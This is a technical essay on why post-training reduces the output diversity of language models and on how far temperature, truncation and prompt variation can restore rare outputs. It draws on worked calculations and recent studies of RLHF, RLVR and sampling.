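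Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether a base model's log-probability predicted which response raters found more helpful. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. When log-probability differed by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found the more typical response more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

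They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, which is 1.6 to 11.7 percentage points above chance, although the paper's text gives the range as 4 to 12. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of these datasets, so not all of the results reflect human preferences. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Clear writing, for example, may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α would measure quality.

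The estimates also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give γ = 6.7 if used directly, but only 1.03 if spread over a response of 200 tokens. Even a γ of 1.03 matters for text that is unusual throughout. If a 200-token response were half a nat per token less likely than its rival, its probability relative to that rival would fall by a further factor of 17. The data support a bias towards typical text, but they don't establish how much of the collapse it causes.

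### The single-peaked target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings make a narrow distribution the correct solution to the training problem. If so, even perfect optimisation and unlimited data would not help.

Part of their argument is that weak penalties greatly magnify small differences in reward. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally probable responses about 10^43 times as likely as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two good responses the same score, so nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring ones.

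If two correct answers earn equal rewards and one starts out 15 times as likely as the other, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. This is a weaker form of collapse than a narrowing of the distribution, because it only preserves an existing imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as many-peaked only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so a base model can fail their test before any post-training.

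When a rare response has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which is more probable after training. In the invented example above, the excellent answer becomes more probable than the common one once β falls below about 0.03. A weak penalty can therefore make a rare response more likely if the scorer ranks it first, but nearly eliminate one ranked just below the top.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and some researchers swap the two distributions in the penalty to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then becomes β × p₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Responses with equal rewards still keep their starting ratios, and the result can still have a single peak, but the two penalties differ greatly in the tail. Because the probabilities must add up to one, Λ exceeds the highest reward by at most β, so a response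 whose reward is d below the highest keeps at least β/(β + d) of its starting probability. For a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is at least 1/101, whereas the usual penalty can reduce its probability by a factor of 10^43. This supports the argument in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that the choice of penalty is a neglected way to reduce diversity collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Each response above a quality threshold gets the reward of the most probable good response, plus a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times less probable it is than that response under the starting model. The bonus exactly cancels the differences in starting probability, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar construction to make penalised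 RL reproduce a chosen mixture of two peaks. The narrowness comes from the combination of reward, β and starting model, not from the penalty alone.

### Imitating a few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of demonstrations, which is highest when the model's distribution matches theirs. A response's probability should therefore become its share of the demonstrations, whatever its starting probability p₀ under the base model.

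Suppose a base model gives a certain kind of proof once in 1,000 draws and is then trained to imitate equal numbers of demonstrations from two teacher models. If one teacher gives that proof once in a million draws and the other never does, the training target is 1 in 2 million, which is 2,000 times rarer than in the base model. If the first teacher instead gives it once in 50 draws, the target is 1 in 100, or ten times the base rate. Imitation can therefore remove almost any response that the teachers rarely or never give, even an excellent one. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its diversity when it was trained on the reasoning traces of two models.

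Training on a finite dataset removes more rare responses because many never appear in the data. If a teacher gives a response once in 1,000 draws and the dataset has 100 demonstrations of that kind of task, there is about a 90% chance that the response is missing. In practice, training usually stops before the model matches its demonstrations exactly, so some of the base model's distribution survives, but imitation without a penalty for diverging from the base model doesn't guarantee how much.

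### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

When β is zero, the exponential formula no longer applies. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that pure reward maximisation encourages a model to put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective does not preserve their starting ratios, and their final ratios depend on how the model learns.

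A small calculation shows how post-training usually changes the probability of a rare output. The model in this example has only three possible responses: a common correct one, a rare correct one and a wrong one. Each has its own adjustable score. The table shows the results of exact gradient ascent on the expected reward, with no sampling noise.

| Correct in total | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Ratio |
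|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (start) | 20% | 2% | 10:1 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 1.7% | 52:1 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 169:1 |

Each training step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the common correct answer becomes even more likely relative to the rare one, although both earn the same reward. Without a KL penalty, the chance that 100 samples include the rare answer falls from 87% to 44%, mostly after the model is already 90% correct. The optimum with the penalty would preserve the 10:1 ratio between the two answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse.

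Real models share parameters across all prompts and responses, so they may not follow this calculation closely. But random sampling strengthens the same tendency, because training reinforces only the correct responses it happens to sample.

### Overtraining on solved problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an automatic checker, can raise single-attempt accuracy while lowering coverage at large k. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem per pass and no KL penalty.

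They argue that once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, more training on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256. At a success rate of 1/8, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is already (7/8)^256, or about 10^-15. The extra training still moves probability towards the most common correct solutions, and because the parameters are shared, it can also make rare correct answers to other problems less likely. During training, the share of problems with seven or eight successes in eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so the model had little left to learn from most of the later updates.

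Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average accuracy on two other mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yuan and colleagues also trained models only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. In the no-success group, every update lowers the probability of a wrong answer that the model has just produced. That probability moves to other responses, which may include rare correct ones.

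The claim that a single success means a problem is solved is a little too strong. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 produces at least one success in eight attempts about 0.8% of the time, yet its pass@256 is only 23%. Yuan and colleagues' proposed method allows for this uncertainty. The experiments also used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### Committing to the wrong answer

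*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) focuses on problems where the correct answer is too rare for training to find. Zhou points out that the exact optimum of the penalised objective would raise the probability of every correct answer, so a loss of coverage must come from training on finite samples.

Zhou divides a model's responses to a problem into correct ones, with total probability w, and wrong ones, with total probability 1 − w. The probability that a batch of eight attempts contains no correct response is (1 − w)^8, which is 43% when w is 0.10, 92% when w is 0.01 and 98% when w is 0.002. GRPO, the RL method he studied, compares each reward with the average of its batch. If all eight attempts are wrong, their rewards are equal and the problem contributes no direct learning signal. Updates from other problems still change the shared parameters and sharpen the distribution,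 so the rare correct answer may become even rarer before training has reinforced it often enough.

Zhou simplifies the end result to a threshold in w. Above the threshold, the model puts all its probability on the correct group, and below it, on the wrong one. A problem with w = 0.01 has a 92% chance of a correct answer within 256 attempts, but that chance falls to zero if all the probability moves to the wrong group.

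To test this, he trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 percentage points on problems that the base model solved in under 10% of attempts but had a good chance of solving within 256. He then changed the training for problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, replacing the reward with a penalty for diverging from the base model. With this change, pass@256 on the rarely solved problems stayed about level.

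The losses therefore occur where the theory predicts, but the detailed counts need checking. Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 of the vulnerable problems but only 201 problems in total, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set. He also did not track individual answers through training, so the sequence of events that leads the model to commit to a wrong answer remains a hypothesis.

Yuan and colleagues improve coverage by training on problems without a success and leaving out solved ones, whereas Zhou keeps the model from changing on problems without a success and trains on the others. Zhou's result suggests that updates on solved problems need not reduce coverage if something protects rare answers to the other problems. The two studies used different models, data and training signals, and neither tested the other's remedy, so they don't show which updates cause most of the loss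 in coverage.

### Zero probability and negligible probability

A response with a probability of 10^-9 has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples, and it takes about 3 billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Most users therefore can't distinguish it from a response with zero probability, which won't appear in any number of samples.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every possible action a nonzero probability and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. A sampler making a billion draws per second for the age of the universe would make about 4 × 10^26 draws, and would almost certainly never produce a response that is 10^43 times less likely than another.

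Penalised RL and typicality bias therefore make probabilities negligible but not zero. The target probability of a response can be exactly zero in imitation if no teacher gives that response, and in RL without a penalty if another response earns a higher reward. Even then, finite training doesn't reach zero, because the final step of a language model gives every token a positive probability, apart from rounding. Overtraining and wrong commitment also leave a small probability, although Zhou's simplified model sets it to zero. Exact zeros usually come from sampling settings such as top-p.

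In principle, further training with penalised RL can make a response with a probability of 10^-9 common again if its reward is high enough, but it can't raise a probability of exactly zero. In practice, training that uses only the model's own samples will almost never draw either kind of response.

A sample with no correct answers doesn't show whether a model never produces them or produces them only rarely. Yuan and colleagues found that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, and took this as evidence of new ability. But by the rule of three, 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so RL may have amplified correct answers that the base model already gave occasionally. When a researcher has the text of a rare response and access to the model's token probabilities, multiplying them gives the response's probability, even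 if it is as low as 10^-43. This doesn't give the total probability of the tail of rare responses, which may include many others that nobody has written down.

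## What temperature can and cannot restore

If post-training has made a wanted response rare, the cheapest way to try to bring it back is to raise the temperature, written T. At temperature T, the sampling software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

p_T(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T), summed over all tokens v

Sampling at T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures increase the ratio between the probabilities of a more likely and a less likely token, and higher temperatures reduce it, so a ratio of 10:1 becomes 100:1 at T = 0.5 and about 3:1 at T = 2.

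Suppose that at one step a model gives the usual token a probability of 0.90 and a valid alternative 0.09. It spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10,000 nonsense tokens, so each has a probability of one in a million.

| T | Usual token | Valid alternative | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 79.6% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| 1.5 | 43.7% | 9.4% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 2.7% | 88.9% |

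Raising the temperature narrows the gap between the two valid tokens, but each of the 10,000 nonsense tokens gains proportionally more than either valid one. The probability of the less likely valid token peaks at about 12% near T = 1.27, and by T = 2 it is well below its starting value.

The damage grows with length. If a response consists of twenty such steps, its chance of containing no nonsense is 82% at T = 1, 16% at T = 1.2, and about 1 in 300,000 at T = 1.5. Real models can do worse, because one bad token makes the next more likely to be bad. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that a model's uncertainty about its next token rises slowly with temperature and then suddenly jumps. When they instead fed the model text it had written at T = 0, its uncertainty at the same high temperatures did not jump, so the jump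 comes mostly from the faulty text already written rather than from the flattening itself.

### Why heating tokens does not undo the sharpening of responses

Some kinds of post-training sharpen the distribution over whole responses. Typicality bias, for example, would raise the probability of each response to a power γ. Sampling at T = γ would not generally reverse this, because temperature acts on one token at a time.

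Suppose a model writes two-token responses. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. Only one token can follow A, while ten equally likely tokens can follow B. The single A response therefore has probability 0.5, and each B response has probability 0.05. Training then squares these response probabilities and renormalises them, which gives the A response probability 10/11 and each B response 1/110.

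Taking the square root of the whole-response probabilities and renormalizing would restore the original distribution exactly, but a token temperature of 2 does not. It changes the odds of A against B from 10:1 to about 3.2:1, so A gets 76% instead of its original 50%, and each of the ten B responses gets 2.4% instead of 5%. Temperature doesn't change the second step, because the ten tokens there are already equally likely. Only an infinite temperature would make A and B equally likely, and it would also make every other token in the vocabulary as likely as they are.

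The software renormalises after each prefix separately, so the number of continuations after B doesn't affect the first-step odds at the higher temperature. Zenn and Geiping (2026) state more generally in *When are likely answers right?* that no single token temperature reproduces a power of the whole-response distribution unless the normalising sums are the same after every prefix the model can reach.

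### Truncation puts a hard limit on reach

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Common rules are top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens; top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a total probability of p; and min-p, which keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

Software often applies temperature before truncation. In the worked example, T = 2 followed by min-p at 0.05 removes all the nonsense and leaves the valid alternative with a 24% probability. Top-k with k = 2 gives the same result. Top-p works badly here because, even at T = 1.5, the two valid tokens have only 53% of the probability, so top-p at 0.95 also keeps about 8,900 nonsense tokens.

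A cut-off that is too strict makes some responses impossible to sample. At T = 1, top-p at 0.90 keeps only the usual token, so a response that needs the alternative will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Low temperature alone, with T above zero, makes unlikely tokens rarer without removing them.

### Valid and invalid tokens are mixed together

Heating and truncating can work well in the example because both valid tokens rank far above all the nonsense. A May 2026 study of 14 language models tested whether real distributions look like this. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, call a token valid if at least one acceptable response continues from it, and they distinguish two properties:

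- **Order calibration** means that every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- **Shape calibration** means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses that continue from it.

Shape calibration is the stricter requirement. It also treats all valid responses as equally desirable, which suits a request for random digits better than one for a story.

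To test whether a Qwen3.5 model ranks good tokens above bad ones, the researchers interrupted it in the middle of a story, forced it to continue from different candidate tokens, and had a language model judge the results. After the opening word "In", the tokens at ranks 1, 507 ("ebriated"), 35,007 ("Darth") and 42,273 ("cartoons") all led to good stories, while rank 208 produced the non-word "Ineeded" and rank 508 switched to Chinese. No cut-off in such a list keeps all the good tokens and drops all the bad ones. The problem got worse over the next two tokens, and larger models were only slightly better.

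The judge agreed with human labels in only 81% of cases, so some of the mixing may be labelling error. The choice of continuation seems to matter less, since sampling ten continuations per token instead of taking the most probable one hardly changed the results.

Two theorems in the study describe how small losses at each step compound. The first applies to any rule that cuts off a ranked list of tokens, even if the cut-off changes at each step. Suppose that at many steps, the rule can exclude invalid tokens only by also discarding a fixed share of the valid continuations. If the rule keeps nearly all responses valid, the share of valid responses it can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. For example, if each of 20 steps discards a fifth of the valid continuations, about 1% of the valid responses remain reachable.

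The second theorem assumes perfect order to isolate the effect of temperature. Diversity here is the effective number of valid responses, computed from their entropy, divided by the actual number. If token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, any temperature low enough to keep responses valid also favours the top-ranked valid tokens over the other valid ones. With two valid tokens at every step and 95% of responses valid, diversity is at most about 80% per step, or 11% after ten steps. As the required validity approaches 100%, the limit falls to one half per step.

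Both theorems apply to a sampler that must keep nearly every response valid. Best-of-n search doesn't have this requirement, because its scorer can discard invalid responses.

### Random digits and US states

Some tasks have a known list of valid answers, so outputs can be checked without a judge. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for two, three or four random digits and computed the exact probability of every possible sequence. A few sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more probable, but it also increased the share of invalid output. This trade-off was worse for longer sequences.

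The researchers also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. When they only raised the temperature, invalid answers again took a substantial share before the states became equally likely. They then set a cut-off rule to keep as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid tokens at each step, without identifying which tokens were valid. Combined with a higher temperature, this rule reached full validity and full diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and standard truncation failed only because it cut in the wrong place. In the digit task, even this rule fell short when the sum of the digits was limited, which means that some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

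For open-ended prompts, the researchers built an oracle filter that restricted sampling to tokens the judge had found valid. The filter applied to the first two tokens, and the model then continued normally. They compared it with standard sampling rules, each tuned to maximize diversity while keeping at least 80% of responses valid.

| Rule | Average embedding distance between responses |
|---|---|
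| Oracle filter | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No truncation | 0.25 |

The reported spreads are 0.11 to 0.15, about as large as the gaps, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The result still suggests that the models had valid openings that rank-based rules could not separate from bad ones. Nobody could use this filter in practice, because it requires judging each token before sampling.

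The study also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.5. When asked to name a random city in the world, it answered "Valparaíso, Chile" in the vast majority of cases, with or without the user's chat history. That test used the default temperature, so it illustrates the collapse but not how raising the temperature would affect it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not establish which stages of training cause the miscalibration.

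### The best temperature for n samples

For a single prompt with a perfect scorer, the best temperature does not depend on n. It is always the one that gives the highest p, the chance that a single sample is a hit, because tail reach rises with p at every n. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, credits earlier work with this observation and asks why the best temperature for a whole benchmark still tends to rise with n. In an early example, OpenAI's Codex, the best temperature was about 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100.

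The best temperature can depend on the number of samples, n, because problems differ in difficulty. With one sample, the score depends mostly on problems the model usually solves, and a higher temperature tends to make it solve them less often. With hundreds of samples, the model solves those problems at almost any reasonable temperature, so the score depends on hard problems, which may benefit from a higher temperature. Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as n grows if coverage has a single peak in temperature and if raising the temperature always helps harder problems proportionally more, or hurts them proportionally less.

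Without those conditions, the best temperature can fall as the number of samples grows. In one of Jeong's examples, the success rate is 0.7 − 0.6t on a fifth of the problems and 0.2 + 0.6t on the rest, where t is a temperature between 0 and 1. The best t is 1 for a single sample and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 as the number of samples increases further.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the effect in four post-trained models, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The table gives the temperature with the highest coverage on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on MATH-500.

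| Benchmark and model | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
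| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The best temperature usually rises with n, but with 1,024 samples it is still between 0.7 and 1.3. In these data, a larger n is mostly a reason to raise a low temperature toward 1, where the model samples from its own distribution, and much less often a reason to go above 1.

For individual questions, the success rate almost always had a single peak as temperature varied. Orly and colleagues fitted curves that can have only one peak, so the evidence for this shape comes from the raw measurements, which rarely departed from it.

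### Spreading samples over several temperatures

Mixing temperatures might help, since different questions have different best temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, report an average gain of 7.3 percentage points in coverage for four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. But they compared 1,024 samples at T = 0.6 with 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures, so the mixture had twelve times as many attempts.

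A fairer comparison used Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. At a single temperature, increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no additional problems after GPT-5 checked the reasoning and rejected lucky guesses. Spreading the samples over several temperatures solved two more problems, which raised coverage by 6.67 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. Their main example is a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. This result is compatible with no difference between the two temperatures, because a model with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 13% of the time.

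Orly and colleagues computed the best mixture of temperatures for each n and found that it hardly improved on a single well-chosen temperature. Splitting the samples between two temperatures halves the number drawn at each, so on hard questions a specialised temperature helps only if its success rate is more than double that of a compromise temperature. Spreading the samples evenly over the whole range did somewhat worse than the best single temperature but better than the worst ones, so it is a reasonable default when nobody can tune the temperature.

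### Does post-training make temperature useless?

Orly and colleagues' measurements contradict the commentary *Generative AI mode collapse*, which claims that post-training makes temperature useless because a tuned model's distribution is the same at all temperatures. The table shows the coverage of Mistral 7B Instruct on 359 LiveCodeBench questions, after the team excluded those with an estimated success rate below 1 in 1,000 at every temperature.

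| T | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 37.3% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.7 | 17.1% | 47.0% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 14.3% | 46.6% | 89.1% |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | 27.3% | 65.9% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Temperature has little effect on a single sample's result between T = 0.1 and T = 0.7. With 512 samples, however, coverage more than doubles between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0. Eight samples at T = 1.0 give the same coverage as 512 at T = 0.1.

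Du and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B even shows the opposite. On competition mathematics, the best temperature was lowest for the base model, higher for the instruction-tuned version, and highest for a version trained specifically for mathematics. A more concentrated model can apparently be sampled at a higher temperature before its output breaks down.

The claim that temperature cannot restore diversity is better supported when the aim is a realistic spread of answers. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), higher temperatures changed the effective number of rating categories by less than 0.5 for most models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that a Phi-3 model answering as various personas still varied too little at high temperatures. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), which tested about ten models, raising the temperature increased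 the variety of concepts across answers only about a third as much as changing the prompt did.

Both kinds of result can hold for the same model. Suppose the usual answer has a probability of 0.9999 and the only alternative has 0.0001. At T = 1.5, the alternative's probability rises to about 0.2%. A user who reads twenty answers will almost certainly see no difference, but the chance that 1,000 samples include the alternative rises from 9.5% to 88%. This assumes that the higher temperature doesn't also shift much probability to nonsense answers.

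### When heating helps a search

Heating helps best-of-n under two conditions. The wanted output has to gain probability, and the scorer has to reject nonsense cheaply.

Jeong gives an exact test for the first condition. If temperature acted on whole responses, a small increase would make the wanted responses more probable exactly when their average log-probability is below the average for all responses at the current temperature. For token temperature and a single wanted response, the same comparison applies at each token, and the sum of the differences determines whether the response becomes more probable.

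In the twenty-step example, raising T from 1 to 1.2 can make an unusual response more or less likely. A response that takes the valid alternative at three steps and the usual token at the other seventeen is already unusual, but it becomes 3.7 times less likely, because it loses more probability at the seventeen ordinary steps than it gains at the three unusual ones. A response that takes the alternative at eight steps becomes 1.9 times as likely. Raising the temperature therefore shifts probability towards text that is unusual throughout and away from text with one or two rare but decisive choices, such as a standard proof with a single surprising step.

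Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness among responses to the same prompt. We therefore can't assume that correct answers are the improbable ones, and we have to measure how raising the temperature affects results on a given problem.

The second condition depends on the scorer. A compiler and a test suite reject broken programs automatically, while a person has to read each candidate. Learned reward models are riskier because they make mistakes at large n even without a higher temperature. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), the coverage of a small Gemma model kept rising with n, but the accuracy of best-of-n with a reward model generally fell, and it fell faster at higher temperatures.

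Even an automatic checker can accept random answers if the right one is easy to guess. Orly and colleagues also used Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters believe, and kept only questions that the models usually got wrong. On these questions, the best temperatures for 1,024 samples ranged from about 1.6 to 3.0. Each question has 15 options, so 64 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, and much of the apparent benefit of high temperatures on this test may come from guessing.

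A researcher who already has the text of a desired response can check the first condition without sampling. They can rescale the model's token probabilities to several temperatures and compare the response's exact probability at each one.

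## What varying the prompt can and cannot restore

Temperature rescales the token probabilities a model computes for one prompt. A different prompt makes the model compute different probabilities, so an output that almost never appears under one wording may be fairly common under another. Someone who sends several versions of a request therefore samples from a mixture of output distributions, one for each version.

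Suppose ten prompts ask for the same thing. One of them gives the wanted output 5% of the time and the other nine never do, but the user doesn't know which one works. If the user picks one prompt at random and draws 100 samples from it, the chance of success is 0.1 × (1 − 0.95^100), or about 10%. If the user instead draws ten samples from each prompt, the chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 1,000 samples, the chance is about 10% using one prompt and about 99% splitting the samples evenly across all ten.

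### Why spreading samples over prompts helps

Let pᵢ be the probability of a hit under prompt i, and suppose there are K prompts. If all n samples go to one prompt chosen at random, the chance of missing is the ordinary average of the K numbers (1 − pᵢ)^n. If each prompt gets n/K samples, the chance of missing is the geometric mean of the same K numbers. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average, so

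(Π (1 − pᵢ)^n)^(1/K) ≤ (1/K) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^n

An even split therefore never does worse than using one randomly chosen prompt for all the samples, and the two do equally well only when all the prompts are equally good. Picking a new prompt at random for each sample falls in between. In the example, it succeeds 39% of the time, slightly less than the even split, because chance sometimes gives the good prompt fewer than ten samples.

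Spreading samples over several prompts helps a lot only when a single prompt would otherwise get more samples than are useful. If the good prompt gave the wanted output 0.05% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of getting it at least once in 100 samples would be 0.49% with one randomly chosen prompt and 0.50% with the samples spread evenly over all ten. The difference is small because, at such a low rate, each extra sample on the good prompt raises the chance of success almost as much as the first.

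The inequality compares the even split only with a random choice among the ten prompts, so the even split can still do worse than the best prompt or the user's original wording. If the original wording gave the output 2% of the time, 100 samples from it would include the output 87% of the time, more than twice as often as the even split over the ten variants. Varying the prompt can therefore reduce tail reach if the new versions are worse on average.

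### Five ways to vary a request

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* separates the choice of what to write about from the choice of words. Let z be the idea behind a response y, such as the setting of a story or the algorithm of a program. The probability of the response to prompt x is then a sum over ideas:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

If post-training has concentrated P(z | x) on a few ideas, a new prompt can restore variety in content only by making other ideas more likely. Common ways of varying the prompt do this differently.

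| Change to the prompt | How it can bring in other ideas | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Some wordings suggest a different approach | The meaning stays the same, so the ideas do too |
| Changed role or perspective | The model associates different ideas with different roles | The role affects only the tone |
| Idea chosen first | The prompt fixes z directly | The ideas themselves are repetitive or bad |
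| Random string as a seed | The string shifts the token probabilities by accident | The model ignores it |
| Several answers in one response | Earlier answers discourage repeats | Every list contains the same answers |

Every call already uses fresh random numbers, so near-copies don't come from a shortage of randomness. Adding a random string to the prompt can help only if it changes the model's probabilities. It is more dependable to use the randomness outside the model, by having software pick an idea at random from a long list and put it in the prompt.

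### Relevant changes help, trivial and irrelevant ones don't

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a version of the mixture argument for best-of-n with a perfect scorer. They show that varied prompts reduce failures faster as n grows if the chance of failure varies between prompts by at least a minimum amount and each changed prompt, used alone, does almost as well as the original. The second condition excludes cases like the one above, where the original wording was better than its variants. Wang and colleagues treat this condition as a guideline for choosing prompts, which users should test before relying on a change.

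They also conclude that varied prompts leave fewer problems unsolved with unlimited samples. That advantage disappears if the model gives every string a nonzero probability, so what matters in practice is how many samples it takes to get a correct answer.

To test how relevant the added text has to be, the team had GPT-4o-mini attempt mathematics and programming problems 40 times each, with five kinds of addition to the prompt. The additions were ideas unrelated to the task (such as flavours for baking recipes), loosely related ideas, ideas for solving the problem, a rephrasing of the question, and an exact repetition of it. Success was highest with ideas for solving the problem. The unrelated ideas and the exact repetition brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse.

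The mixture argument explains both failures. Repeating the question leaves the success probability about the same on every prompt, so there are no differences to exploit. Adding an unrelated idea changes the prompt a lot but does not steer the model toward a different solution.

A test on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, also supports this. With 100 samples per task, coverage was 82.1% with the plain prompt and 81.6% when the prompt included an irrelevant passage of nonsense poetry, the closest of these tests to a random seed. The poetry did not make the programs more varied either. Their average word-based similarity was 0.217 with it and 0.215 without it. Assigned roles such as "mentor" or "innovator" raised coverage only to 82.6%. Instructions that suggested different problem-solving strategies raised coverage to 89.9% and lowered the similarity to 0.163.

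Wang and colleagues also had models write ideas, then inserted one into each prompt. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage with 100 samples.

| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added idea | 78.5% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.0% | 74.0% | 94.5% |
| Four different models | 87.0% | 79.0% | 95.1% |

Ideas from four models worked best on all three benchmarks and produced the least similar solutions. The gains are moderate, though. On HumanEval, the best method solved seven more of the 164 problems than the plain prompt. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, so more varied answers can raise coverage there simply by naming more of the options.

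The main comparisons use the unmodified prompt as the baseline, so they don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of better prompting. A good strategy or idea in the prompt may raise the success rate of every sample, in which case 100 samples from the single best prompt might do as well as 100 spread over many prompts.

The gains persisted at every temperature tested on HumanEval and when the model reasoned step by step. They also persisted when GPT-4o-mini scored the solutions, but the criteria for success were lenient. A mathematics problem counted as solved if any of the ten solutions that the model rated highest was correct, and a programming solution had to pass only one of ten tests that the model had written. Varied prompts brought no consistent improvement with majority voting.

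### Several answers in one response

Answers listed in one response are not independent draws, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. This dependence can be an advantage, because the model usually avoids repeating itself and so tends to spread the answers out. The extremal index describes a different kind of dependence, which makes extreme values cluster.

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and ten others with probability 0.01 each. Five separate calls have a 4.9% chance of including a particular rare answer. If the model instead lists five different answers, choosing each in the same proportions but skipping those already used, the list almost always contains the common answer and four of the ten rare ones. It therefore has a 40% chance of including that particular rare answer, which would take about 51 separate calls to match.

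Real lists can fall well short of this. If the model writes the same five answers in every list, 100 lists contain 500 answers but only five different ones, and requesting more lists won't add any. Lists also tend to get worse as they get longer, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend requesting a few answers per call and making several calls.

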